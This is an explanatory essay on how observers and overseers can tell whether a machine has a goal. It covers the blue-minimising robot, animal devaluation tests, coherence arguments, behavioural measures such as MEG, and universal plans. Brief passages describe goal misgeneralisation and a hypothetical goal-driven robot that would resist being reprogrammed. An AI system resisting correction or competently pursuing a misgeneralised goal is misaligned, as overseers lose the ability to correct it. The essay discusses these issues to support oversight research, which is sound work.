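The designer's remark could apply to all these programs, but they respond differently to experiments. Against players who leave the centre alone, the program with poor tactics should keep its queen at home, while the program with the plain instruction should still bring it out. Blocking the queen would also help distinguish them. A program that planned to bring the queen out early would move a pawn to let it through, but one that reaches the queen only after rejecting its other pieces has no reason to clear a path. Someone who attributes the goal to the program will therefore correctly predict that the queen will come out, but may wrongly predict what the program will do to get it out. The programs also need different repairs, since changing how a program scores opening moves would not affect an explicit instruction.

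### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward a little, sweeps the camera around and measures the average colour of what it sees. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at that part of the scene and carries on. People watching it would say it exists to destroy blue things. It might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells stained with blue dye.

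Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. On every visit the robot ignores the projector and fires through the hologram, with no effect. A system trying to reduce the amount of blue would destroy the projector. Next, Alexander fits the robot's camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to prevent this or correct for it afterwards, and starts shooting yellow things.

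Alexander also imagines adding a human-level intelligence in a side module that can observe the robot but can't control it. The module might understand holograms perfectly and be horrified at the yellow targets, but the laser would still fire as before. Someone could keep attributing a goal to the robot by refining that goal, for instance to "minimise whatever looks blue through the current lens, except holograms". Alexander regards this as overfitting to past data. In his view the robot minimises nothing, and is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He thinks the goal belonged to the people who commissioned the robot, and was lost when they turned the goal into code.

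If the robot stores "blue" as a setting, an engineer running the swap test can change it to "red", and the robot will shoot red things. But the setting represents what triggers the laser, not a room with nothing red in it. A red hologram would show the difference, because the robot would keep firing at it. An engineer who swaps a state therefore has to check what outcome the system then brings about in more than one environment.

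One reader objected from control theory that, in the environment the robot was built for, firing at blue things reduces their number, just as a boiler warms a room. On this view, the program explains how the robot has its goal and doesn't show that the goal is unreal. A room full of things the laser can't damage would defeat the robot but wouldn't show that it had no goal. Alexander replied that a real goal holds steady when the context changes. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, whereas the blue-minimising robot would not even remove the lens. They disagree largely about how wide a range of circumstances an outcome must hold in to count as a goal. The robot has a tacit goal of removing blue objects in ordinary rooms, but no goal that would lead it to defend itself against lenses.

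Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, proposed a robot that behaves the same way but works differently inside. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn another colour. Its utility function gives blue cells a negative score. This robot does choose actions for their predicted consequences. But the world is not a grid of cells with built-in colours, so Wei Dai asked what the robot "actually wants". One reply was that it wants to take whatever action its current model predicts will leave the fewest blue cells, and that this may not correspond to any consistent preference about the real world.

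Wei Dai's robot weakens the idea that an explicit objective settles what a machine is for. An engineer could read the utility function exactly and still not know what it implies about holograms. Observation is also limited, because the two robots fire at the same things, and only someone who opened them up and edited the utility function could tell them apart. They would behave differently if someone improved their knowledge. If an engineer gave Wei Dai's robot a better model that included projectors, and carried the dislike of blue over into it, the robot would have a reason to shoot the projector. Teaching Alexander's robot about projectors would change nothing, because no part of it uses that knowledge to choose a target.

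Armstrong also considers engineers training the robot instead, with a reward for blasting blue objects. The robot then looks more like a badly designed maximiser than a machine with no purpose. He treats the failure as a concept breaking down in new settings. During training, "blue", "cancer cell" and "thing that earns reward" apply to nearly the same objects, but later they apply to different ones. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when training leaves a system competently pursuing the wrong one of several outcomes that coincided during training.

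Armstrong proposes a robot that notices when its reward fits several possible goals, acts cautiously with respect to all of them, and asks its programmers which one they meant. He accepts that this behavior would not arise naturally and that engineers would have to design it in. The robot would also need a way to store and compare the candidate goals, which a purely reactive controller lacks. The programmers of such a controller have to notice the ambiguity themselves and ask which goal they meant.

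### Maes's agents with goals

Maes argued that situated agents, which deal with their surroundings directly through sensors and motors, can have goals without a central planner. In hand-built controllers such as Brooks's, she wrote, the goals typically exist only in the designer's mind, if they exist at all. But an agent can also hold explicit goals that change over time and vary in strength, like hunger and thirst. Maes had designed agents of this kind two decades before Alexander contrasted executing behaviour with maximising utility, and that contrast leaves them out.

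Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, presents a network of modules. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can act, a list of the effects it should produce, and an activation level, which is a number that measures how relevant the module is at the moment. According to *Maes Nets*, a set of lecture notes, users set the goals, the facts come from the environment, and activation spreads from both through the links between modules. When a module has enough activation, it acts, and the spreading continues.

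Suppose the office robot had such a network, with the goal "battery charged" growing stronger as the battery runs down. The docking module lists a charged battery as its effect, so it receives activation from the goal. It can act only at the dock, so it passes activation back to a module that drives towards the lamp. That module's conditions already hold, so the robot sets off. If a user replaced the goal with "air sampled in the kitchen", activation would flow to other modules and the robot would go to the kitchen instead.

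This controller passes the swap test, although it never writes out a complete plan. Maes describes the spreading of activation as a limited form of prediction and planning, so the network isn't purely reactive either. However, Maes warns that the agent's choices can only be as good as the designer's description of what each action does. If the designer wrote that driving to the brightest light leads to the dock, the network will drive to the window in pursuit of its explicit goal of charging its battery.

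### Food the animal no longer wants

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food or out of habit. Experimenters can't edit the rat's goal directly, but they can change how much it wants the food. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual steps of this procedure, called outcome devaluation. Rodents first learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenter then makes that food less desirable to half of them by letting them eat their fill of it or by teaching them to associate it with illness. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Finally, all the animals can press the lever again, but pressing no longer produces food.

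The test is run without food because an animal that received food could learn afresh that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without food, it can press less only by combining what it learned about the lever with what it learned separately about the food. After moderate training, animals that no longer want the food press less than the others, but after extensive training they press about as much.

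*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) uses a simulation in which food is worth +1 at first and −1 once the experimenter has paired it with poison. Two simplified, hypothetical learners could each either press or rest, with resting worth 0. The first stores a value for each action. After training, it has 1 for pressing and 0 for resting, so it presses. The second stores two facts, that pressing leads to food and that food is worth 1. It calculates that pressing is worth 1, so it presses too.

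Both learners then discover, away from the lever, that the food is worth −1. The planner changes its second fact, calculates that pressing is worth −1, and rests without needing a trial. The learner with stored values has not pressed since the change, so its value for pressing is still 1 and it presses. That value reflects how good pressing was, but not that food was the reason. If the lever delivered the poisoned food, this learner would eat several poisoned meals before its value for pressing fell below zero, just as the delivery cart wasted trips on the locked door.

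Stored action values contain no explicit goal that an engineer could replace. Maes describes Q-learning, a popular value-based method, as filling in a table with a value for every combination of situation and action. With 1,000 situations and four actions, the table has 4,000 entries. A new goal can make any of them wrong, so the learner has to start from scratch.

The devaluation test and the swap test can give different results. The goto program passes the swap test because it drives to any destination an engineer stores in loc. It fails the devaluation test because, if that destination becomes dangerous, it keeps going until someone changes loc. The program has a represented goal but cannot judge whether the goal is still worth reaching. By contrast, an animal that stops pressing after the outcome is devalued has used the outcome's current value to choose its action.

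Recent animal experiments suggest that hours of practice are a poor guide to whether behaviour is still directed at its outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training behaved as expected if habits form with practice. Each mouse served as its own comparison, and pressed less after 45 minutes with the flavour it had earned in training than after the same time with another flavour. But in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. An animal that ignores devaluation may therefore be at an early stage of learning rather than acting from an old habit. The signal that starts each trial also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017),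 each trial began when the lever slid into the cage, and thirteen rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but had lost that sensitivity by the sixth.

### What an overseer can examine

If a controller has a represented goal, an overseer can read the goal before the machine moves, record every change to it, restrict who may change it, and replace it with another on a test bench to confirm that it controls the behaviour. The record has to come from the running system, because a goal like "deploy the queen" may never appear in the source code. An overseer who has read the goal may still not know what it refers to in an unfamiliar room, as Wei Dai's grid of coloured cells shows.

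When a goal is tacit, an overseer needs to examine the controller's rules and surroundings together. For the office robot, an overseer would list the conditions that successful charging depends on (a lamp over the dock, nothing brighter in view, a clear path) and then test what happens when each one fails. Someone could redirect the robot by moving a lamp, without ever touching the software, and the change would not appear in a log of software changes. The overseer may therefore need a rule about blinds and lamps as well as a password on the code.

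The evidence for an attributed goal is a record of predictions made before each trial. The overseer writes down what the robot would do if it wanted to charge and what it would do if it only followed the brightest light. Trials in which the two predictions agree can't decide between them, so even a hundred trips to the dock with the blind down leave the question open. One afternoon with the blind up can answer it, because the predictions then differ. Numerical measures of goal-directedness build on comparisons like this.

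## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

One way to turn such comparisons into a measure is to look for a utility function that the system maximises. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, a maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Any system's behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits does not show that an observer has found the system's goal.

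### A utility function for every behaviour

This problem came up in a debate about whether highly capable AI systems are bound to pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses fruit to illustrate the argument that they are. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple will pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back. They end up with the same apple and less money. According to coherence arguments, anyone who avoids all such predictable losses must be maximising expected utility. Some people inferred that a superintelligent system must also pursue goals, because it would surely avoid these losses.

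Rohin Shah argued against that inference. His first premise is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives the system 1 point whenever it does what it actually does, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 points for anything else. The office robot stuck at the window earns a point every time it steers back towards the glass, and couldn't earn more by doing anything else. His second premise is that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A robot that twitches because its motors are connected to a random number generator isn't trying to twitch, and would do nothing to stop someone switching it off. It follows that fitting a utility function to a system's behaviour doesn't show whether the system has a goal.

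Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this argument but thinks it overlooks that modelling a system as a maximiser, though always possible, is only sometimes a good way to predict it. Fernandez imagines writing a program to predict the twitching robot. The program could print "twitch" over and over. It could instead model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that Shah's contrived utility function scores highest, but it would then be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximiser. The choice of programming language changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

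Fernandez also gives a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to a particular person if that person can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops this way, yet they have no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. Bennett objected on the same grounds to attributing goals to a system merely because its mechanism is unknown. The shortest-program version avoids this objection, but no general procedure can find the shortest program. Another reader pointed out that to test whether a maximiser model fits, an overseer must first work out what the system would do, and could then check directly for the behaviour they were worried about.

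Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can make it look coherent. In her example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes it can't attend. If the program actually has preferences for money and for a better membership, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, and the change will affect its later behaviour. This holds even though an observer could claim that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. Grace concludes that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour but still describe a pressure that makes goal-directed behaviour more likely.

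According to AI Impacts, this pressure acts on a system only if the system detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The office robot meets none of these conditions, though its owners may meet all of them. Grace expects a similar pressure wherever a machine's behaviour conflicts with its makers' preferences. For example, a team that is tired of carrying the robot back to its dock will rewrite the light-steering rule. The robot would then charge more reliably, but it would not necessarily contain a goal any more than before.

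Shah and Grace turned out to agree on a good deal. In the discussion below Grace's essay, Shah explained that he was disputing the inference from "intelligent" to "has goals", and accepted that coherence might strengthen goals that a system already has to some degree. Grace thought this strengthening effect probably disappears for systems with no goals.

Richard Ngo, who also took part in that discussion, thought the main omission was an account of what it means for a real system to be a utility maximiser. Shah had shown that a definition based on behaviour applies to everything. Grace appealed to internal preferences, but she described these as a tendency to favour some outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is also behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points are related to real health, and someone could prove theorems about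 them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still be a great help in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would help with that, but not with design. A behavioural measure of goals may similarly help an overseer decide which systems to examine first, without explaining how any of them works.

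### Agents and devices

A measure can avoid Shah's problem by making the goal compete with another explanation of the same behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is something that pursues a goal fairly well. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

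P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability that the agent explanations together assigned to the actions the system took, and M_d is the same probability for the device explanations. Each is higher when its explanations predicted those actions and lower when they spread probability over many alternatives.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible rule tables. Modelled as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a wrong move at each step.

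When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. They also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts its path more simply than a desire to avoid walls does. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took a roundabout route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even a clumsy trip there was difficult to explain without a goal.

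The conclusion also depends on which explanations the observer includes. In one run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation fitted better when Orseau and colleagues assumed that agents never change goals, but the agent explanation fitted much better when they allowed occasional changes. The method can also favour a poor explanation. It gave a triangle moving at random for 100 steps a 92 per cent chance of being a device, although random guessing would have predicted those moves slightly better than either explanation.

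Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline agent, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Their other example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from 2016. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. Describing its mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. An entirely reactive system can therefore count as an agent on this measure.

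### Drawing policies at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward function, and ask how many reward functions it is optimal for. They compare two ways of drawing a policy. Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks one at random from all possible policies. Uniform reward sampling (URS) picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that function. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

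G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

In a small invented example, a cart can be in room A or room B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It has four possible policies: end up in A, end up in B, stay wherever it is, or keep switching. UPS gives each a probability of ¼. URS gives each room a random reward, and the best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "End up in A" and "end up in B" therefore each have a probability of ½ under URS, so their ratio is 2. The other two policies are optimal only if the rooms have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero, so their ratio is 0. Shah's construction doesn't raise their ratio, because one contrived reward function has almost no weight among all the possible ones.

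In larger environments nobody can count the reward functions, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from URS, the ratio is p/(1 − p). They also use a third method that puts reward on only a few states, because a policy that reaches a rare reward probably has to account for distant consequences.

The results are mixed. In randomly generated environments with ten states, policies with higher ratios tended to avoid staying put and to pass through states that gave them more options, as expected of reward-seeking policies. In less structured environments, policies optimal for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all policies, so there was little for the ratio to detect.

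The measure did worse in Taxi, a simulated game with 500 states in which a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera took trained policies and changed 70 or 80 of their actions so that the cab got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera call their tests of generalisation in this game inconclusive. The ratio is clearly defined, but a classifier trained to estimate it can instead learn another feature that separates the two groups of policies.

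### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a blind guess does. MEG is based on Dennett's intentional stance and applies to a decision D in a causal model, which describes which variables affect which others. D is goal-directed with respect to a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimising U" predicts D well.

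A utility function doesn't yield a prediction by itself, because systems can pursue the same goal with different degrees of skill. So for every level of expected utility that the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the maximum avoids assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. They then use whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour:

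MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

In this formula, π is the observed policy and π′ is one of the maximally random policies. Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. The first logarithm measures how well π′ predicted the choice, and the second measures how well a blind guess would have predicted it. Σ sums the differences over all decisions, and E_π averages over what happens when the observed policy runs. The logarithms are natural.

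The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse observes which. It then goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. In this case, each policy π′ assigns each move a probability proportional to exp(β × the move's expected utility), where β sets how strongly the goal affects the choice. The probability of going to the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2.

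The average log probability of a correct prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. For a blind guess it is log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best π′ predicts every move with certainty, so the average log probability is log 1, or 0, and the score is 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can put a minus sign in front of the score when a policy does worse than chance. They also prove that doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero if the system can't affect the outcome. The maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 5 in one task and 10 in another doesn't mean the second system is twice as goal-directed.

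If nobody knows what goal the system might have, researchers can calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest score. This could bring back Shah's problem, because if the class includes functions of the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues prevent this by letting utility depend only on specified outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function that values every outcome equally still fits any behaviour, but it scores zero because it predicts random movement.

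The same paper proves that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if the office robot's steering affects its battery only by getting it to the dock, the robot scores at least as high for reaching the dock as for being charged. An overseer worried about goals for next week can therefore look for evidence in what the system brings about tomorrow. But the score can't show which outcome, if either, is the final goal.

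### A lookup table and a planner

Two lines of code can make a mouse always reach the cheese, by sending it left if the cheese is on the left and right if it is on the right. A more elaborate mouse could do equally well by storing "get cheese" as a goal, predicting where each move would lead, and choosing the one that reaches the cheese. Both mice score 0.69 on MEG. MEG uses only the probabilities of actions, so it detects whether behaviour is directed at a goal, but not the mechanism that produces it.

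This makes MEG suitable for reactive controllers, since an overseer can apply it without first finding a goal inside them. But a high score is not evidence that a controller represents a goal or makes plans. The difference between scoring high and having a goal or plan matters when someone changes the corridor, as it did for the delivery cart and its locked door.

### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes it one square further up, towards the cliff. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10, and every other square −1.

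The first experiment tested a good policy altered to act at random on a fixed share of its moves. With 10 per cent random moves, its goal-directedness score, measured against the environment's own reward, was 2.4. The score fell to 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.008 at 90 per cent. With the best-fitting utility function, found by search, in place of that reward, the scores at the same three levels were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

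The second experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward falls by about half, though not steadily. When more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a goal made up of only those squares predicts its path better. MEG can therefore give a higher score to a more specific goal than the one the designers gave the system.

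The search can get stuck on a second-best answer, so its result is only a lower bound. With one goal square, it should have scored at least 37.8, because it could in principle represent the true reward, but it averaged 34.3. The scores also drop steeply when a policy makes a few mistakes. Every optimal policy scored at least 16.8 for the true reward, but the policy with 10 per cent random moves scored 2.4. This is probably because MEG models a goal-directed system as making most of its mistakes where they do little harm, and these random moves were just as likely beside the cliff. A controller with an occasional fault might get a low score even if an observer could see where it was heading.

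### What the score depends on

The result depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. For example, someone who measured only the office robot's distance from the kitchen would find almost no evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goals.

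MEG also requires access to the environment. Recordings of past behaviour aren't enough, because calculating MEG involves working out what other policies would have achieved. This is easy in a simulated grid but much harder in a hospital or on a public road. The calculation may also become impractical when there are many variables, and the published experiments are small.

MEG's most serious limitation for reactive controllers is that its scores may not hold when the environment changes, because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations the system meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them into different parts of the environment. The office robot, for example, can score equally well for reaching the dock and for reaching the brightest light as long as the blind stays down. MacDermott and colleagues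 suggest deliberately changing the environment and measuring the score again, to separate goals that still predict behaviour from those that predicted it only before the change, but they leave this to future work.

### Later measures and a challenge

Tom Everitt, who helped to develop MEG, worked on a different measure for language models a year later. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the pursuit of a goal from the ability to achieve it. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant capabilities that a system uses:

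GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured that well while building. If random choices gave towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use of its ability gave 17, and the model's own towers averaged 16, it would score 0.5. Most of the models tested in early 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task.

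This score needs careful interpretation when applied to a reactive controller. The office robot's winter record shows that it can dock. On a sunny afternoon it drives to the window every time, whereas a robot that wandered at random would sometimes run into the dock. Its score for charging would therefore be negative, although nothing in the robot opposes charging. Everitt and colleagues recognise a related problem with using persistence as a sign of goal-directedness. A language model that keeps taking measurements may just be stuck repeating itself, and we can't distinguish this from deliberate effort by counting measurements.

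*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness from behaviour can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it might want to stop another mouse getting it, and each goal can be split into finer ones indefinitely. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model an observer chose for it. They prefer to observe how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations with several agents.

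Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no single number can establish a system's goal, and MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this when they describe MEG as evidence relative to chosen variables. But an overseer rarely needs to choose among all conceivable goals, and a single test, such as raising the blind, can distinguish between two of them. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them.

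*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity. This lets evaluators judge actions against what the system believes as well as against the facts. The paper cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's world model and its real environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. A robot that drives to the window because it wrongly believes the dock is there has a different fault from one that follows light, even if both take the same path.

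## Whether competence requires an internal model or plan

The office robot docks reliably all winter without storing anything about the room, so some competence requires neither a model nor a plan. It is less clear whether a controller could handle hundreds of varied tasks without either. If it could, an overseer might face a very capable machine that never predicts the effects of its own actions. Otherwise, any machine that capable would contain information about its surroundings, and perhaps plans, that an overseer could look for.

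### Universal plans

One way to get capable behaviour from a reactive machine is to plan everything in advance. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) describes a planner that receives a goal but no starting point. It produces a universal plan, which specifies a reaction for every situation the planner anticipates. The robot itself never plans. It observes its situation, performs the matching action and observes again, so it can carry on even if somebody sabotages its work.

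Two years later Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that such a plan would be far too large. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can meet 2ⁿ different situations, so a table with one row per situation has 8 rows for three sensors and about a billion for 30. Replacing the table with an electronic circuit that computes each action usually doesn't help, because the number of possible plans grows much faster than the number of small circuits. With one yes-or-no action, three sensors allow 2⁸ = 256 plans, and five allow 2³², over four billion. A typical plan therefore needs a circuit with something like 2ⁿ gates.

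This count applies to a typical plan among all possible plans, but useful plans may have much more structure. Suppose the office robot had three yes-or-no sensors, for an obstacle, a low battery and a light on its left, so that its table had eight rows. The rule "if there is an obstacle, turn away" fills in four of them, and "otherwise, if the battery is not low, wander" fills in two more. Chapman (1989) adds in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that Ginsberg's reasoning would also prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

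Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 possible situations. Chapman responded with Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks. In a demonstration with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, a circuit of just 152 gates made all the decisions. Blockhead keeps a few markers on places in the image. It moves one to the bottom of the stack being copied, reads the letter there, and finds another block with the same letter. It moves anything on top of that block to the table, puts the block in place, and goes on to the next letter. It never records which blocks were in the way, because they go on the table whatever their letters are, so a vast number of arrangements call for the same response.

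Blockhead's circuit is small partly because its visual system can find a block with a given letter anywhere in view. Chapman gave that system direct access to the simulated blocks rather than real images. Ginsberg had already criticized Nilsson's solution to the fruitcake problem on similar grounds, because it relied on sensors designed specially for that problem. Blockhead's markers are also a form of memory, so it is reactive only in the looser sense that allows a little stored state.

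Ginsberg has a better argument about problems that need a new solution. In Ginsberg's example, someone is stacking two blocks, and a baby moves the first whenever they go to fetch the second. After a few rounds, the person might carry both blocks together or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is, and it is hard to see how a designer could list them all. Ginsberg accepts that an approximate table is good enough for walking or playing a video game, and that a machine can prepare for every reasonably likely event. But when something unlikely happens, the machine must either plan again or remain limited by what its designers foresaw, as the office robot is when someone raises the blind.

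*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) argues in reply that universal plans use more memory to save time, which is often worthwhile. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later calculated that the memory needed for a world of N blocks grows only as N³, although such a world has roughly Nᴺ states. With ten blocks, there are roughly ten billion states, but the size of the plan is a constant multiple of 1,000. The plans stay this small because their rules use variables, so one rule about "any block on top of x" covers every pair of blocks.

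This kind of compression has a limit. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Bäckström considered universal plans that are small, choose each action quickly, and always reach the goal if it is reachable. They proved that some families of problems have no such plan, even one that uses variables, unless the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes of computational problems, collapses. Most theorists doubt that it collapses, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems, so a plan with all three properties would also solve the puzzles quickly.

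A universal plan is easy to build if it can be either large or slow. An enormous decision tree can store the right action for every state and look it up quickly. Alternatively, a small program can run a full planner at every step, perform the first action of the resulting plan, and discard the rest. Both machines map the current situation to an action and remember nothing between steps. From outside, they look alike, except perhaps in their timing.

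### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a well-known result in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, but their proof establishes much less than they claim. They conclude in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that good regulation requires making a model, and that the brain must therefore model its environment.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. The outcome depends on an event in the system and on the regulator's response to it. Suppose a successful regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another. Both responses must lead to the same outcome, because otherwise the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by favouring one of them. One response is therefore redundant,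 and the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same event in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because it maps each event in the system to a response.

A fixed set of reactions is a very weak kind of model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that such a set could give the same response to every event. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

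Conant and Ashby's definition of success is also weak. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If a regulator tries to clean them and sometimes fails, the outcome is uncertain. A regulator that does nothing counts as good, because the streets are reliably filthy. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed regular outcomes were desirable.

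In Wentworth's repaired theorem, the regulator receives information about the system and stores what it may need before it learns its task. Suppose there are so many possible tasks that any difference in what the regulator should expect about the system would change the best action in at least one of them. The regulator must then store everything the early information revealed about the system. If it had known the task from the start, it could have stored only the best action for that task.

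Virgo, Biehl and colleagues use a different notion of a model in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They count a machine as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the machine and its surroundings stay in acceptable states forever. They prove that an observer can then assign a belief about the surroundings to each of the machine's internal states, so that the beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. These beliefs are the model, and they may be trivial. For example, a machine with only one internal state can have only one belief, which amounts to "conditions are such that this machine works".

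When the blind is down, an observer could say that the office robot believes the lamp is the brightest thing in the room. Raising the blind makes this belief false, although the robot does not store it internally. Virgo and colleagues hold that such beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the machine, as in Dennett's intentional stance.

### How a choice between goals reveals a world model

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an estimate, with limited error, of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

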